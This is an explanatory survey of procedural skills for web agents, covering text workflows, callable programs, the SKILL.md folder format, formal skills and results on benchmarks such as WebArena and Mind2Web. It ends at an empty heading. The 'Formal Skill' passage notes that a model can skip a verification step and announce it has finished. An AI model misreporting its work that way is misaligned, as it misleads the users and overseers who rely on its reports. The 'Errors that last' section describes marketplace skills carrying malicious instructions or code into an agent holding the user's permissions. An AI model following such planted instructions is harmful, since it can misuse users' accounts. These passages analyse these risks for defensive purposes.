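# Reusable procedural skills for web agents: text workflows, callable programs and repairable skill artifacts

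## What is a web agent, and what counts as a procedural skill?

A web agent is a language model that operates websites. A user gives it a task in ordinary words, such as "add these headphones to my wish list". The agent reads the page, clicks or types something, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until it finishes or reaches its step limit. A procedural skill is a stored routine that the agent can reuse for a recurring task, such as searching a particular shop or inviting a colleague to a code repository. An agent without stored skills has to work out the routine again each time. Over the past few years, researchers have built systems that save these routines, some as written instructions and some as programs.

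### The loop

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's loop in a form that later papers largely share. At each step, the agent produces one action based on the instruction, the current observation of the page, and a record of what it has seen and done so far. The browser executes the action, the website moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation.

An observation includes only what the page shows. The state also includes the database behind the site, which the agent never sees and which can differ from the page. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*) built websites that sometimes confirm a change while the server keeps the old data. Agents running on six recent models failed 70% of the runs with these false confirmations.

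The agent may see the page as a screenshot or as text. The fullest text version is the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code. The accessibility tree is a reduced version, optimised for screen readers and similar aids, which lists each element's role, its text and a few properties. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, warn that even an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and a raw DOM can exceed a million.

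A primitive action is one basic browser operation. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents fifteen. Most are things a person does with a mouse and keyboard, such as clicking, hovering, filling in a field, scrolling, choosing from a menu, going to an address or changing tabs. Two others let the agent send the user a message or report that the task is impossible. The agent has to combine these actions to do anything more complicated. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task.

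The language model inside the agent is its backbone model. The harness is the software around the model, which turns pages into observations, executes actions, keeps the history and stops the agent after a set number of steps. Yin and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses, one that supplied the page as text with labelled elements and another that supplied only screenshots. On the same unmodified websites, with the same limit of 40 actions, the models scored 21 to 51 percentage points lower with screenshots. GPT-5.4 passed about 61% of the tasks with the text harness and about 10% with the screenshot harness. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, which includes any stored skills.

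### Four actions on a shopping site

Saving a product to a shop's wish list makes a convenient example, because it is short and already contains the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues print a version with blanks where the product's name and link should go. With those blanks filled by made-up values (the headphones and the number 1533), the raw actions look like this:

```
fill(621, "Sony Bluetooth headphones")   # type the name in the search box
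click(478)                               # press the search button
click(1533)                              # open the product
click(1769)                              # press "Add to Wish List"
```

An agent can't save these four lines and run them again tomorrow, first because the element numbers can change. Zhou and colleagues explain that the software walks through the page's tree and attaches an identifier to each element as it goes. In their example, `click [1582]` presses "Add to Cart" because the current observation lists that button as 1582. The same button can get a different number when the page's contents are different. In examples that Wang and colleagues collected from a single shopping site, the search box is 621 in one, 565 in another, and 473 and 595 in two more.

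Even within the four lines, the numbers refer to different pages. The first two actions take place on the page where the agent started, the third on the search results page, and the fourth on the product page. Screenshots have the same problem. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) draws a numbered box around every element the agent can use, and those numbers also hold only for the current page.

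Harnesses differ in how they handle an element number from an earlier observation. Yin and colleagues' software rejects any number missing from the current observation, so the agent at least gets an error. If the number now belongs to something else on the new page, the agent clicks the wrong element.

A stored step therefore needs a selector, meaning a rule for finding its button, link or field on whatever page is open. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give two ways to press the upvote button on a forum post. The first, `click("169")`, uses the number the software has assigned to the button. The second is a line of code that finds the form containing the text "17705" and presses the first button inside it, so it doesn't depend on that numbering. But 17705 looks very much like the post's vote count, and if it is, the selector stops working as soon as anybody votes, including the agent.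 Writing a selector means guessing which features of a page won't change.

The product name is easier to handle. It belongs to one task, so a reusable version replaces it with a parameter, a slot that the agent fills in each time. The third click is harder than either, because the right link depends on the product and on what the search returned that day. Neither a fixed number nor a fixed position in the list will work. The skill needs an instruction like "open the result that matches the name", and someone or something has to judge which result matches.

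Induction is the step that turns recorded trajectories into a general skill. It involves more than cleaning up the numbers and names. *Workflow-to-Skill* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded runs contain redundant and accidental steps, and can also lack steps that are rarely needed but matter for safety. The wish-list record, for example, doesn't show whether the shopper has to be signed in, what to do if the search finds nothing, or how to confirm that the item reached the list.

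That last check can be programmed. For one wish-list task, Koh and colleagues' scoring program opens the wish-list page, finds the product photo with a selector, and uses an image model to check whether it shows a green polo shirt.

### Three parts of a skill

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a "reusable procedural artifact with bounded scope" and writes it as a triple, S = (M, R, C). M is the procedure, a document of instructions that the agent can load and follow. R is the set of supporting resources, such as reference documents, templates and scripts. C is the set of conditions under which the skill applies, which the agent uses to decide when to fetch it.

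For the wish list, M would be the four steps with the product name left open. R might hold a script that runs the search. C would limit the skill to this shop and to requests that name a product to save for later.

The survey does not require every system to fill in all three parts, and web-agent systems often don't. In the survey's scheme, the instructions are always text and any code counts as a resource. Some web agents keep little more than a Python function, with a short description at the top that serves as both instructions and conditions. It makes sense to count these functions as skills too. The procedure can be a text workflow, which the model reads and carries out itself, or a callable skill, which is a program the agent runs with one call. A skill library is the collection of skills available to an agent, often kept separately for each website.

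Skills are easy to confuse with memory and tools. Zhang and colleagues say that memory stores facts and preferences, tools expose primitive capabilities, and skills describe how to combine those capabilities for a recurring job. For example, "This shopper prefers over-ear headphones" is a fact in memory, `click` is a tool, and the steps for getting from a product name to a saved item are a skill. The survey similarly notes that a search tool comes with no guidance on when to search or what to do with the results.

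The line between tool and skill blurs once a system has stored the wish-list routine as a program, because the agent then calls it exactly as it calls `click`. The skill still differs from the tool because it contains an ordered set of steps that a person or another program can open, test and edit. People use the term "skill artifact" when they want to stress that the steps are open to inspection and change.

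The word "procedural" narrows the category a little further. Zhang and colleagues' classification of skills includes instructions like "write in a professional tone" and bare wrappers around documentation. Neither contains a workflow, which by their definition requires at least two ordered steps. The wish-list routine meets this requirement.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill" differently, to mean interaction abilities such as dragging a slider. It trains these abilities into a small model's weights using about 3,100 practice trajectories. The model gets better at dragging sliders, but there is no stored routine that anyone could read or repair.

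### Where the numbers come from

Most of the evidence about skills consists of success rates on a few benchmarks. These benchmarks differ mainly in the kind of website the agent faces, which affects what we can conclude about stored skills from the results.

MiniWoB is the oldest and simplest of these benchmarks, a set of small artificial pages that each test one kind of interaction, such as filling in a form. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced an extension, MiniWoB++, which adds longer tasks and layouts that vary randomly.

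*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on saved copies of real web pages rather than live sites. It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 sites, and the average page has 1,135 elements, compared with 28 in MiniWoB++. Scoring compares each of the agent's steps with the step a human recorded. A task succeeds only if every step matches, so an agent that finds a different valid route still fails. Separate test sets cover new tasks on familiar sites, new sites, and new subject areas.

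WebArena, from Zhou, Xu and colleagues, has 812 tasks on working websites that researchers host themselves, including a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's administration pages. It checks whether the agent achieved the result, regardless of how. The tasks come from 241 templates, so an agent sees each kind of request about three times on average, which should suit agents that store routines. VisualWebArena, from Koh and colleagues, follows the same design, with 910 tasks that require understanding images, spread across three self-hosted sites.

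WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test agents on the live web. *WebVoyager* (2024) has 643 tasks, 40 to 45 for each of 15 sites, and uses the model GPT-4V to judge success. It turned out to be rather easy. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. In response, they built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. The same search agent solved 22% of the tasks there.

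Live sites are closer to what users face, but they keep changing. When Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks, 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. Self-hosted sites stay the same from run to run, which makes comparisons fair. For the same reason, WebArena doesn't test a skill library on redesigned pages unless a researcher makes them.

Web agents have improved considerably since the early benchmarks. The best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena paper completed 14.41% of the tasks, against 78.24% for people. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the two best agents on a harder successor with 20 self-hosted applications and 300 tasks, each from its own template. Many of the skill experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the benefits they measured from stored routines may not carry over to a model that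 rarely gets lost without them.

Papers also differ in whether they report gains in percentage points or in relative terms. On WebArena, Wang and colleagues' agent completed 32.7% of tasks without stored skills and 40.4% with them, a gain of 7.7 percentage points, or roughly 60 more tasks out of 812. The paper's abstract reports the same result as a relative gain of 23.5% (7.7 divided by 32.7). A reader who mistakes that figure for percentage points will think the skills helped about three times as much as they did. For the same gain in percentage points, the relative figure is larger when the starting score is lower. For example, an agent that goes from 2% to 4% has a relative gain of 100% but still fails 96% of tasks.

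## Why store a procedure outside the prompt, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to give an agent the wish-list routine is to type the four steps into its prompt. That works for one task, but most agents start the next task from nothing, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks.

Advocates of skills say a routine should be stored as a separate object, so that the agent can reuse it across tasks without planning it again, and people can test it, edit it or give it to a different model. Zhang and colleagues, who build skills from recorded runs, add that people can audit a skill and track its versions, which they can't do with behaviour hidden inside a model.

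Keeping a routine in a file can't by itself make an agent more capable. When the agent uses a text skill, the text goes back into the prompt, so the model reads the same words it would have read if the user had typed them.

The benefits come from three distinct properties. Persistence means the routine remains available after the task ends. Explicit structure means its goal, steps, conditions and checks are separate parts that a person or program can find. Executability means software can carry out the steps without the model choosing each action. A recording of yesterday's wish-list run persists, but it is only a long log of pages and clicks. A written checklist persists and has explicit structure. A Python function can have all three properties, although many lack a description of when an agent should use them.

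Storing the procedure saves the agent some of the planning. An agent with the checklist no longer has to discover that the "Add to Wish List" button is on the product page, but it still has to read every page and choose every click. Only an executable skill removes those page-by-page decisions.

A procedure can be edited one step at a time if it is stored as separate steps. If the agent keeps opening the wrong search result, somebody can rewrite just that step, which is the idea behind repair systems such as ContractSkill. Executable procedures are also easier to test. When a model follows a text checklist and fails, the fault may lie with either the checklist or the model. Testing a program removes one possible cause of failure because no model has to interpret the instructions.

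The routine can be transferred to another model as long as it is stored outside the first model's weights in a form the second can use, such as plain text.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) offers some evidence on structure. It compares raw trajectories, workflows and skills as ways of giving an agent past experience, using the same 83 tasks for each. Skills gave the highest success rate and workflows used the fewest tokens, while raw trajectories did worse than skills on both measures. Persistence can't explain these differences, since all three forms persist. But the forms also keep different information, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure.

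### Recordings, reflections and training

An agent can reuse whole trajectories without turning them into skills. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stored successful trajectories and retrieved them by similarity. On Mind2Web, it compared the website's name, its subject area and the task description. It then put the matching trajectories into the prompt as examples, with observations and actions in order, and the model continued the new trajectory in the same format.

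The main difficulty was space. A single web page could fill the context of the models of the time, so Zheng and colleagues cut each page down before giving it to the model. On Mind2Web they kept only three to five elements per page, while an earlier agent had kept 50. These included the right element only 53% of the time, down from 86%, but the agent chose the correct step more often.

With GPT-3.5, Synapse succeeded in 99.2% of attempts on 64 MiniWoB++ tasks, using demonstrations from 48 of them. On Mind2Web, its share of correct steps was 56% higher, in relative terms, than the earlier agent's. Most of that gain came from shortening the pages and using full trajectories as examples. Looking up similar runs, instead of always showing the same ones, added 1.4 percentage points on new tasks from familiar sites, 1.5 on new sites and 0.2 in new subject areas. The agent still completed at most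 2.4% of whole tasks.

With a stored trajectory, the model also has to generalise each time it reuses the run. If the stored run saved headphones and today's task is to save a kettle, the model has to decide which parts of the run were specific to headphones. Induction generalises the run once, in advance, and a person can check the result.

*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), stores lessons from failed attempts. After each failure, a language model reads the trajectory and writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent then retries the task with that note in its prompt. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, whereas the same agent without the notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

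Writing down a lesson seems to help. On 100 question-answering problems, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a written reflection improved accuracy by 8 percentage points over adding only the latest trajectory. But these notes help the agent retry a task it has just failed, and the system usually keeps only one to three of them. A note such as "I never checked that the item reached the list" is a useful warning, but it doesn't tell a new agent how to save a product.

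Training can instead put the routine into the model's weights, so the agent needs no lookup and no extra text in the prompt. This needed a lot of data, at least in the early systems. Zheng and colleagues report that CC-Net, an agent trained to human level on MiniWoB++, needed 2.4 million demonstrations, or about 6,300 hours of human work. Zhou and colleagues describe knowledge in weights as static and opaque, and often weak in specialised or fast-changing areas. If a shop moves its wish-list button, for example, an editor can change one line of a skill, but a trained model needs more training.

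Training and skills can work together, of course. A model that is better at reading pages will also follow a checklist better.

### From Minecraft programs to web skills

Much of the current work on skill libraries follows the design of *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs, such as one that crafts a wooden axe. The system ran each program and returned any error messages and feedback from the game, which GPT-4 used to revise the code. If a second copy of GPT-4 judged that the task had succeeded, the system added the program to the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, it moved on to another task.

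Each library entry contains a program and an embedding of its description, which the system uses for search. Although the programs are executable, the system still puts the five most relevant ones in GPT-4's prompt for each new task. GPT-4 uses them to write a new program that can call them. For example, a routine for making a shovel can reuse one for making sticks.

To test reuse, Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory and placed it in a new world with four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, Voyager completed all four in each of three runs, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without it, Voyager failed one run and needed 26 to 36 rounds. At least on these tasks, the library mainly reduced the amount of prompting, since the agent could usually succeed without it.

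The researchers also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent program. AutoGPT had failed all 12 runs on these tasks, and with the library it completed four. This is early evidence that one agent can use a skill library built by another. However, both agents used GPT-4, so the test changed the harness but not the backbone model. Three runs per task is also a very small sample.

When the researchers removed the second GPT-4's check before saving, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. The second GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

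Stored programs work well in Minecraft because they call a fixed programming interface, so a call such as `craftItem(bot, "wooden_axe", 1)` means the same thing in every world. A web agent usually has only buttons and links, so adapting Voyager's idea to the web meant finding selectors that keep working and checking results from what the page shows.

*ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches developed since then. Agent Workflow Memory stores written workflows. Agent Skill Induction, which produced the 7.7-point gain on WebArena, stores programs and tests them by running them. SkillWeaver builds functions for a particular website, and PolySkill separates a general goal, such as searching a shop, from the code that does it on one site.

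### A folder with instructions

Outside research, the best-known form of stored skill is a folder. Anthropic introduced its Agent Skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The folder must contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary text. A made-up one for the wish list could look like this:

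```
---
name: save-to-wish-list
description: Saves a named product to the wish list on this shop.
  Use when the shopper wants to keep a product for later.
---
1. Search the shop for the product name.
2. Open the result that matches the name.
3. Press "Add to Wish List".
4. Open the wish list and check that the product is there.
```

The Agent Skills *Specification* limits a skill's name to 64 characters and its description to 1,024. When the agent starts, it sees these two fields for every installed skill. If a description matches the task, the agent reads the rest of the file into its context. The folder can also hold reference documents and scripts, which the agent opens or runs only if it needs them. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure.

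Storing procedures outside the prompt saves many tokens when the collection is large. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the descriptions in a library of 163 skills take up 14,246 tokens, about 7% of a 200,000-token context. The complete instruction files would need 482,506 tokens and wouldn't fit. With all the skills installed and one in use, the median total is 17,103 tokens.

Scripts take up even less context. Anthropic's example skill for PDF forms includes a Python program that lists a form's fields. The agent can run the program without reading the code or the PDF into its context. The program also does the same thing each time, while a model following written instructions may not.

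A SKILL.md folder therefore persists, and its name and description give it a little structure that software can use. Executable code is optional, and most skills don't include any. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 published skills from four sources. Roughly 12% to 16% of the skills from three of the sources had scripts, compared with 44% from the fourth, a marketplace called ClawHub.

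### Should the procedure stay prose?

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Formal Skill* that this format packages the procedure neatly but leaves it as prose. The software can store the instruction "check that the product is there" but can't enforce it, so the model can skip the check and announce that it has finished. The skill also doesn't record which step the agent has reached, so after an error the model has to work that out from the history of the run.

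Their alternative gives the software control over the procedure. A formal skill lists its allowed actions and their inputs in a machine-readable format, and Python code carries the actions out. The skill also keeps a small record of progress. Small programs called hooks run before and after the model's decisions and actions, and use the record to determine what the model may do next. A formal wish-list skill could prevent the agent from finishing until the wish-list page showed the product.

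The paper's worked example is a skill for repairing code. At first, the model can only collect evidence of the bug. It can then change the code, but the software rejects edits to protected files. After a change, the model can only run the checks, and if they fail, it returns to editing. It can't end the task until the checks have passed and the required files exist.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues built FairyClaw, an agent program based on this idea, and compared it with five others on 75 tasks. With GPT-5.4 as the backbone model, FairyClaw scored 0.746 on a scale that combines results, working process and security, barely ahead of the next two programs at 0.744 and 0.740. But it used about 47,000 tokens per task, compared with 80,000 to 109,000 for the other five. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it again used the fewest tokens but came fourth in score.

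The researchers attribute the lower token use to the skill format and to FairyClaw showing the model fewer tools. Their comparison replaces the whole harness, so it can't show whether they are right. A better test would run the same procedure in the same harness, once as a SKILL.md file and once as a formal skill.

Formal skills are also harder to write. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* says that product managers and analysts already write skills, which they can do because a skill is mostly ordinary text. A formal skill needs code, input definitions and sometimes a plan of permitted steps. The *Formal Skill* paper accepts this extra work and suggests that a model could translate a SKILL.md file into the formal version. Somebody would then have to check the translation. Some steps, such as "open the result that matches the name", would still need judgement, whatever the surrounding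 software enforces.

### Building, upkeep and search

People still write most good skills by hand, which is slow. Letting the model write them takes less work, but it may not help. Lu and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, on which human-curated skills raised success by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the models wrote themselves gave no average benefit.

Skills need maintenance after they are written. Zhou and colleagues point out that scripts, like other software, need testing, version tracking and updates to the packages they rely on. If a skill mixes text and code, the two must also be kept consistent. Web skills can go out of date when a site changes. Skill files can also become hard to find. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that marketplaces still listed but that were no longer in their original repositories.

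Running a text skill also uses tokens, but it can lower the total cost of a task. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) finds that input makes up over 97% of the cost of solving its tasks. Clear skills add text but still reduce that cost, because the agent finishes in fewer turns and carries less history from one turn to the next. However, one of the benchmark's four methods for generating skills produced documents so long that the total cost was close to that of using no skill.

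*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that shorter skill documents did not make agents cheaper to run. Providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, and a shortened skill can lose an instruction that the agent needs. The amount of planning a skill saves seems to affect cost more than the skill's length does.

A larger library also makes it harder for the agent to use the right skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the decline came from going from one installed skill to ten, mainly because agents used no skill at all and less often because they chose the wrong one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) finds the same pattern in libraries with up to 10,000 irrelevant skills added. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%, although the useful skills were still installed. *Lost in Implicit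 Routing* notes that strong agents sometimes solve the task without the skill, so success rates alone can hide the problem.

### Errors that last

Suppose the wish-list skill always opens the first search result, which was the right one when somebody recorded the skill. Every agent that uses a copy will sometimes save the wrong product. An agent without the skill could make the same mistake, but it wouldn't be following a mistaken instruction each time.

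Ding and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of persistence. A stored routine can carry an old mistake or a malicious instruction into a new task whose prompt looks safe, so checking only that prompt won't find the problem. Their survey of 435 works found more research on collecting and retrieving stored information than on correcting it or undoing its effects.

Public marketplaces make the problem worse because people install skills that strangers wrote. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates, very short files and other unusable ones, they scanned the remaining 31,132 and found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 (26.1%). Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of containing one.

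That rate covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could cause harm by accident, all of which Liu and colleagues call vulnerabilities. Their mildest category includes failing to specify the exact version of an outside software package, which is poor practice but very common. A smaller group, 5.2% of the skills, had high-severity patterns that the researchers say strongly suggest malicious intent. In a hand-labelled sample, about 13% of their scanner's warnings were false, and it missed 17.5% of the real problems.

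Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases where a scanner had flagged a skill and looked at the software project around each one. With that context, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This doesn't contradict the 26.1%, because the two studies measured different things. A carelessly written skill in an honest project would pass a check for suspicious intent.

A harmless skill can also do more than its user realises. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. About one in twenty received a warning for malicious intent, but half showed evidence that they could run system commands, and 13% showed evidence that they could access passwords or other credentials. Installing a skill grants it no new permissions, but the skill directs an agent that already has the user's permissions.

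These marketplaces mostly serve general-purpose agents, so the figures don't apply directly to a library of web routines. An agent that can only click and type in a browser can't run system commands, but it may be signed in to the user's shop, email and bank accounts.

In principle, a user can read a skill before installing it, which is an advantage over a model's weights. Anthropic advises people to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit anything else thoroughly, including scripts and connections to outside services. The format lets authors list the tools a skill uses, but this list is not a reliable substitute for an audit. Pandey and colleagues found one in only 770 of the 6,061 listings they could check, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. Listing a tool lets the agent use it without asking for confirmation, but doesn't restrict the skill to the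 listed tools.

The work needed to repair a skill depends on how people share it. Correcting a shared wish-list function fixes it for every program that calls it, but if each user has a separate copy of the folder, somebody has to find and update every copy.

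## How do agents store procedures as text?

Text skills are the easiest kind to read and correct, and an agent needs no extra software to use them. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents AWM, a system that turns an agent's past runs into short written routines for websites, called workflows. Later researchers have often compared their own designs with AWM.

### Inside a workflow

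An AWM workflow has a goal and a list of steps. The goal is a line of ordinary text, such as "find a place by its name". Each step has three parts: a description of the page at that point, the reasoning behind the next move, and the action itself, written as a line of code. For the wish list, a made-up workflow might look like this (with labels added to mark the parts):

```
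## shopping: Save a product to the wish list
Goal: Find a named product and save it to the wish list.

Page:      The shop's search box is visible.
Reasoning: I need to find {product-name}, so I will type its name.
Action:    fill('search_box_id', '{product-name}')

Page:      The search box contains {product-name}.
Reasoning: I will run the search.
Action:    click('search_button_id')

Page:      The results page lists several products.
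Reasoning: I need the result whose name matches {product-name}.
Action:    click('matching_result_id')

Page:      The product page for {product-name} is open.
Reasoning: I will save the product.
Action:    click('add_to_wish_list_id')
```

In AWM's main version, the model reads the workflow as an example and then writes its own action for the page it has open. Nothing executes the workflow's action lines, although they look like a program. A workflow can therefore include a step such as "Open the result that matches the name", and the model decides which result matches when it reaches that step.

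The workflows that AWM produced are less tidy than this one. One for the code-hosting site has a slot for the repository's name, but it also contains `fill('130', ...)` and `click('311')`, which use element numbers left over from the original run. A comment beside the second number identifies it as the "Contributors" link, so the model can look for that link on the current page. In the Mind2Web examples, the steps name elements by their visible labels, as in `[textbox] Search Amazon -> TYPE: {search-term}`.

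The format has no place for a final check that the product reached the wish list.

### From recorded runs to workflows

The same language model that operates the website also induces the workflows. It receives a list of tasks with the actions that solved them, along with instructions to extract the sequences that recur across tasks. Each workflow must have at least two steps and must not overlap much with another. The model must also replace specific values with descriptive names. For example, it should extract the sub-task "search for a product on Amazon" from "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address" and turn "dry cat food" into `{product-name}`.

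Under these rules, AWM might split the wish-list routine into two workflows. The search would probably become its own workflow, because many shopping tasks begin with one. The remaining steps, opening the product and pressing "Add to Wish List", are just enough to form the second.

AWM can extract workflows before or during use. The offline version starts with training runs, such as those people recorded for Mind2Web. It puts all the runs from one website into a single prompt, extracts the workflows once, and gives the agent the same set for every test task on that site.

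The online version of AWM has no training runs and starts without workflows. After the agent attempts the first test task, a separately prompted language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer. If the model judges that the attempt succeeded, AWM extracts workflows from it and adds them to the prompt for the next task. New workflows can extend old ones. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name and later used those steps in a workflow for finding the place's zip code.

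A mistaken verdict from the judge puts a faulty workflow into the memory, where it stays for the remaining tasks. On new Mind2Web tasks from familiar sites, GPT-4 got 45.1% of steps right with offline workflows and 43.6% with online ones. Wang, Mao and colleagues attribute some of the online version's errors to incorrect workflows. Using both sets together didn't help. GPT-4 got 44.5% of steps right and completed 1.6% of whole tasks, compared with 4.8% with offline workflows alone and 4.0% with online ones alone.

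AWM keeps a separate memory for each website, with about seven workflows on average. With so few, it can put them all in the prompt and doesn't need to search for the right one.

### Results on WebArena

WebArena has no training runs, so AWM had to work online. With a GPT-4 model from June 2023, Wang, Mao and colleagues report these success rates:

| Agent | All 812 tasks | One task per template |
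|---|---|---|
| AWM | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| SteP, with 14 human-written workflows | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| BrowserGym agent, as published | 23.5% | not reported |
| BrowserGym agent, accessibility tree only | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The published BrowserGym agent read each page's HTML and accessibility tree. AWM's agent read only the tree, so the researchers also ran the BrowserGym agent with only the tree. AWM scored 12 points higher than the published agent and about 20 points higher than the tree-only version.

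The second comparison is the fairer test of the workflows, although its baseline looks a little low. The tree-only agent scored between 14.8% and 25.5% on the five individual websites, and above 17% on four of them, so it's hard to see how its overall score could be 15.0%.

SteP (Sodhi et al., 2023) uses workflows that human experts wrote specifically for WebArena. AWM completed about 20 more of the 812 tasks than SteP did. It was 13 points ahead on maps, but SteP was 8 points ahead on the forum and 6 on the shop. Workflows that a model extracts itself can apparently work about as well as handwritten ones, at least when there are 14 handwritten workflows for the whole benchmark.

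WebArena's tasks come from templates, so a workflow from one task might be little more than a worked answer for the next. To test this, the researchers picked one task at random from each template, and the last column of the table shows the results on these 197 tasks. AWM's score fell by only 2.3 points. Its lead over the tree-only agent shrank to about 13 points, mainly because that agent did better on this sample than on the full benchmark. So most of the benefit doesn't depend on seeing the same kind of request again.

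The agent also averaged 5.9 steps per task, compared with 7.9 for the tree-only baseline. On the map site, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks.

### Whole runs did almost as well

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) tests whether its gain comes from induction, its main idea, by replacing the model that extracts workflows with a few simple rules. The rules group runs with the same sequence of action types, such as click, click, type, and keep one run from each group. They then delete any actions with invalid inputs. They don't split runs into sub-tasks or replace values with named slots, so the agent gets whole runs with their original values.

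On WebArena, this version scored 35.6%, against 35.5% for the workflows a model had extracted. It took 6.3 steps instead of 5.9, because whole runs sometimes include steps that the new task doesn't need.

On WebArena, the rules also used the benchmark's template labels to discard repeated kinds of task, and an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have those labels. Even so, the result suggests that turning runs into general workflows contributed little to success there. The agent seems to benefit from having a few varied, successful runs from the same website in its prompt, and it can generalise from them as it reads. Synapse did something similar with stored trajectories.

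Induction helped a little more on Mind2Web. With GPT-4, the agent got 45.1% of steps right and completed 4.8% of tasks using extracted workflows, compared with 43.4% and 2.0% using the rules. Wang, Mao and colleagues suggest that a concrete example makes the agent more likely to choose similar elements, even when they are wrong for the new task.

The choice between text and code mattered even less. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the action lines as ordinary sentences, so that `click` with a button's name became "click the submit button". On Mind2Web, the text version got 45.4% of steps right and the code version 45.1%. The code version completed more whole tasks, 4.8% against 3.6%, but at such low rates this amounts to a few tasks. Both versions were still something for the model to read, so the result doesn't tell us what happens when software runs the code. (The paper also tried making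 workflows callable as single actions, with a small further gain in step accuracy.)

Workflows were less effective when they included more page detail. With GPT-3.5, the agent got 34.6% of steps correct using short written descriptions of each page, 33.8% using filtered HTML, and 32.9% using both. This was partly because the filter had removed every correct element 47% of the time.

None of the WebArena tests removes the judge or gives the agent workflows from the wrong website, though either change would help explain the gain. If unfiltered runs worked equally well, the judge would be unnecessary.

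### Adding conditions to each stage

Lu and colleagues, who built ContractSkill, say that skills written by models tend to omit the conditions for starting, the evidence of success and any plan for recovery. *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (Tan, Gao and Wu, 2026) adds the first two to a text memory.

The Hierarchical Memory Tree (HMT) splits each successful run into three levels. The top level is the user's intent, such as booking a flight. The middle level contains stages, such as filtering the results, each with conditions that should hold on the page before and after it. The bottom level contains the actions. Each action describes its element by features such as role, label and position, and omits the element number.

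In such a tree, "save a product to the wish list" would be an intent. One of its stages might start when a product page is visible and end when the wish list contains the product. The agent looks up the stage that fits the current page instead of reading a whole workflow from the top.

To find that stage, HMT gives each candidate g a score:

Score(g) = 0.7 × similarity(g) + 0.3 × condition match(g)

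The similarity measure uses embeddings to compare the stage with the task, the recent actions and the current page. The condition match is a cruder measure that divides the number of words shared by the stage's conditions and a summary of the page by the number of distinct words across the two. A model called the planner then picks a stage from the best candidates, and another model, the actor, finds the element that fits the stored description. If the planner isn't confident, the system widens the search. If that also fails, the agent continues without the memory.

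With GPT-4, HMT completed 38.7% of WebArena tasks, and 36.2% when the conditions were removed. A much simpler version, which retrieved single steps from a flat list, completed 32.1%. As in the AWM ablation, most of the benefit seems to come from a plain store of successful experience, with the added structure contributing a few more points.

Tan and colleagues list AWM at 35.5%, its published score, so they probably didn't rerun it. AWM relied on a model to judge which runs had succeeded. The description of HMT mentions only monitoring the "success status" of each run. If that status came from the benchmark's own scoring program, HMT had more reliable material to learn from, which could explain part of its 3.2-point lead.

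The element descriptions matter most when the website is new. On unfamiliar Mind2Web sites, HMT got 39.7% of steps right, but only 12.4% with the original element identifiers restored. On WebArena, where the memories come from the same sites as the tasks, the same change reduced task success only from 38.7% to 34.5%.

Descriptions and conditions can also be wrong. In one failure, the agent needed to press "Load more posts" but had stored only that the button's text contains "more", so it pressed "Show more replies". In another, a click opened a pop-up window, but the stored condition required a new address or a page reload for success, so the planner treated the click as failed and kept repeating it. A wish-list button that updates the page without reloading it could cause the same loop.

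### Storing the pages as a map

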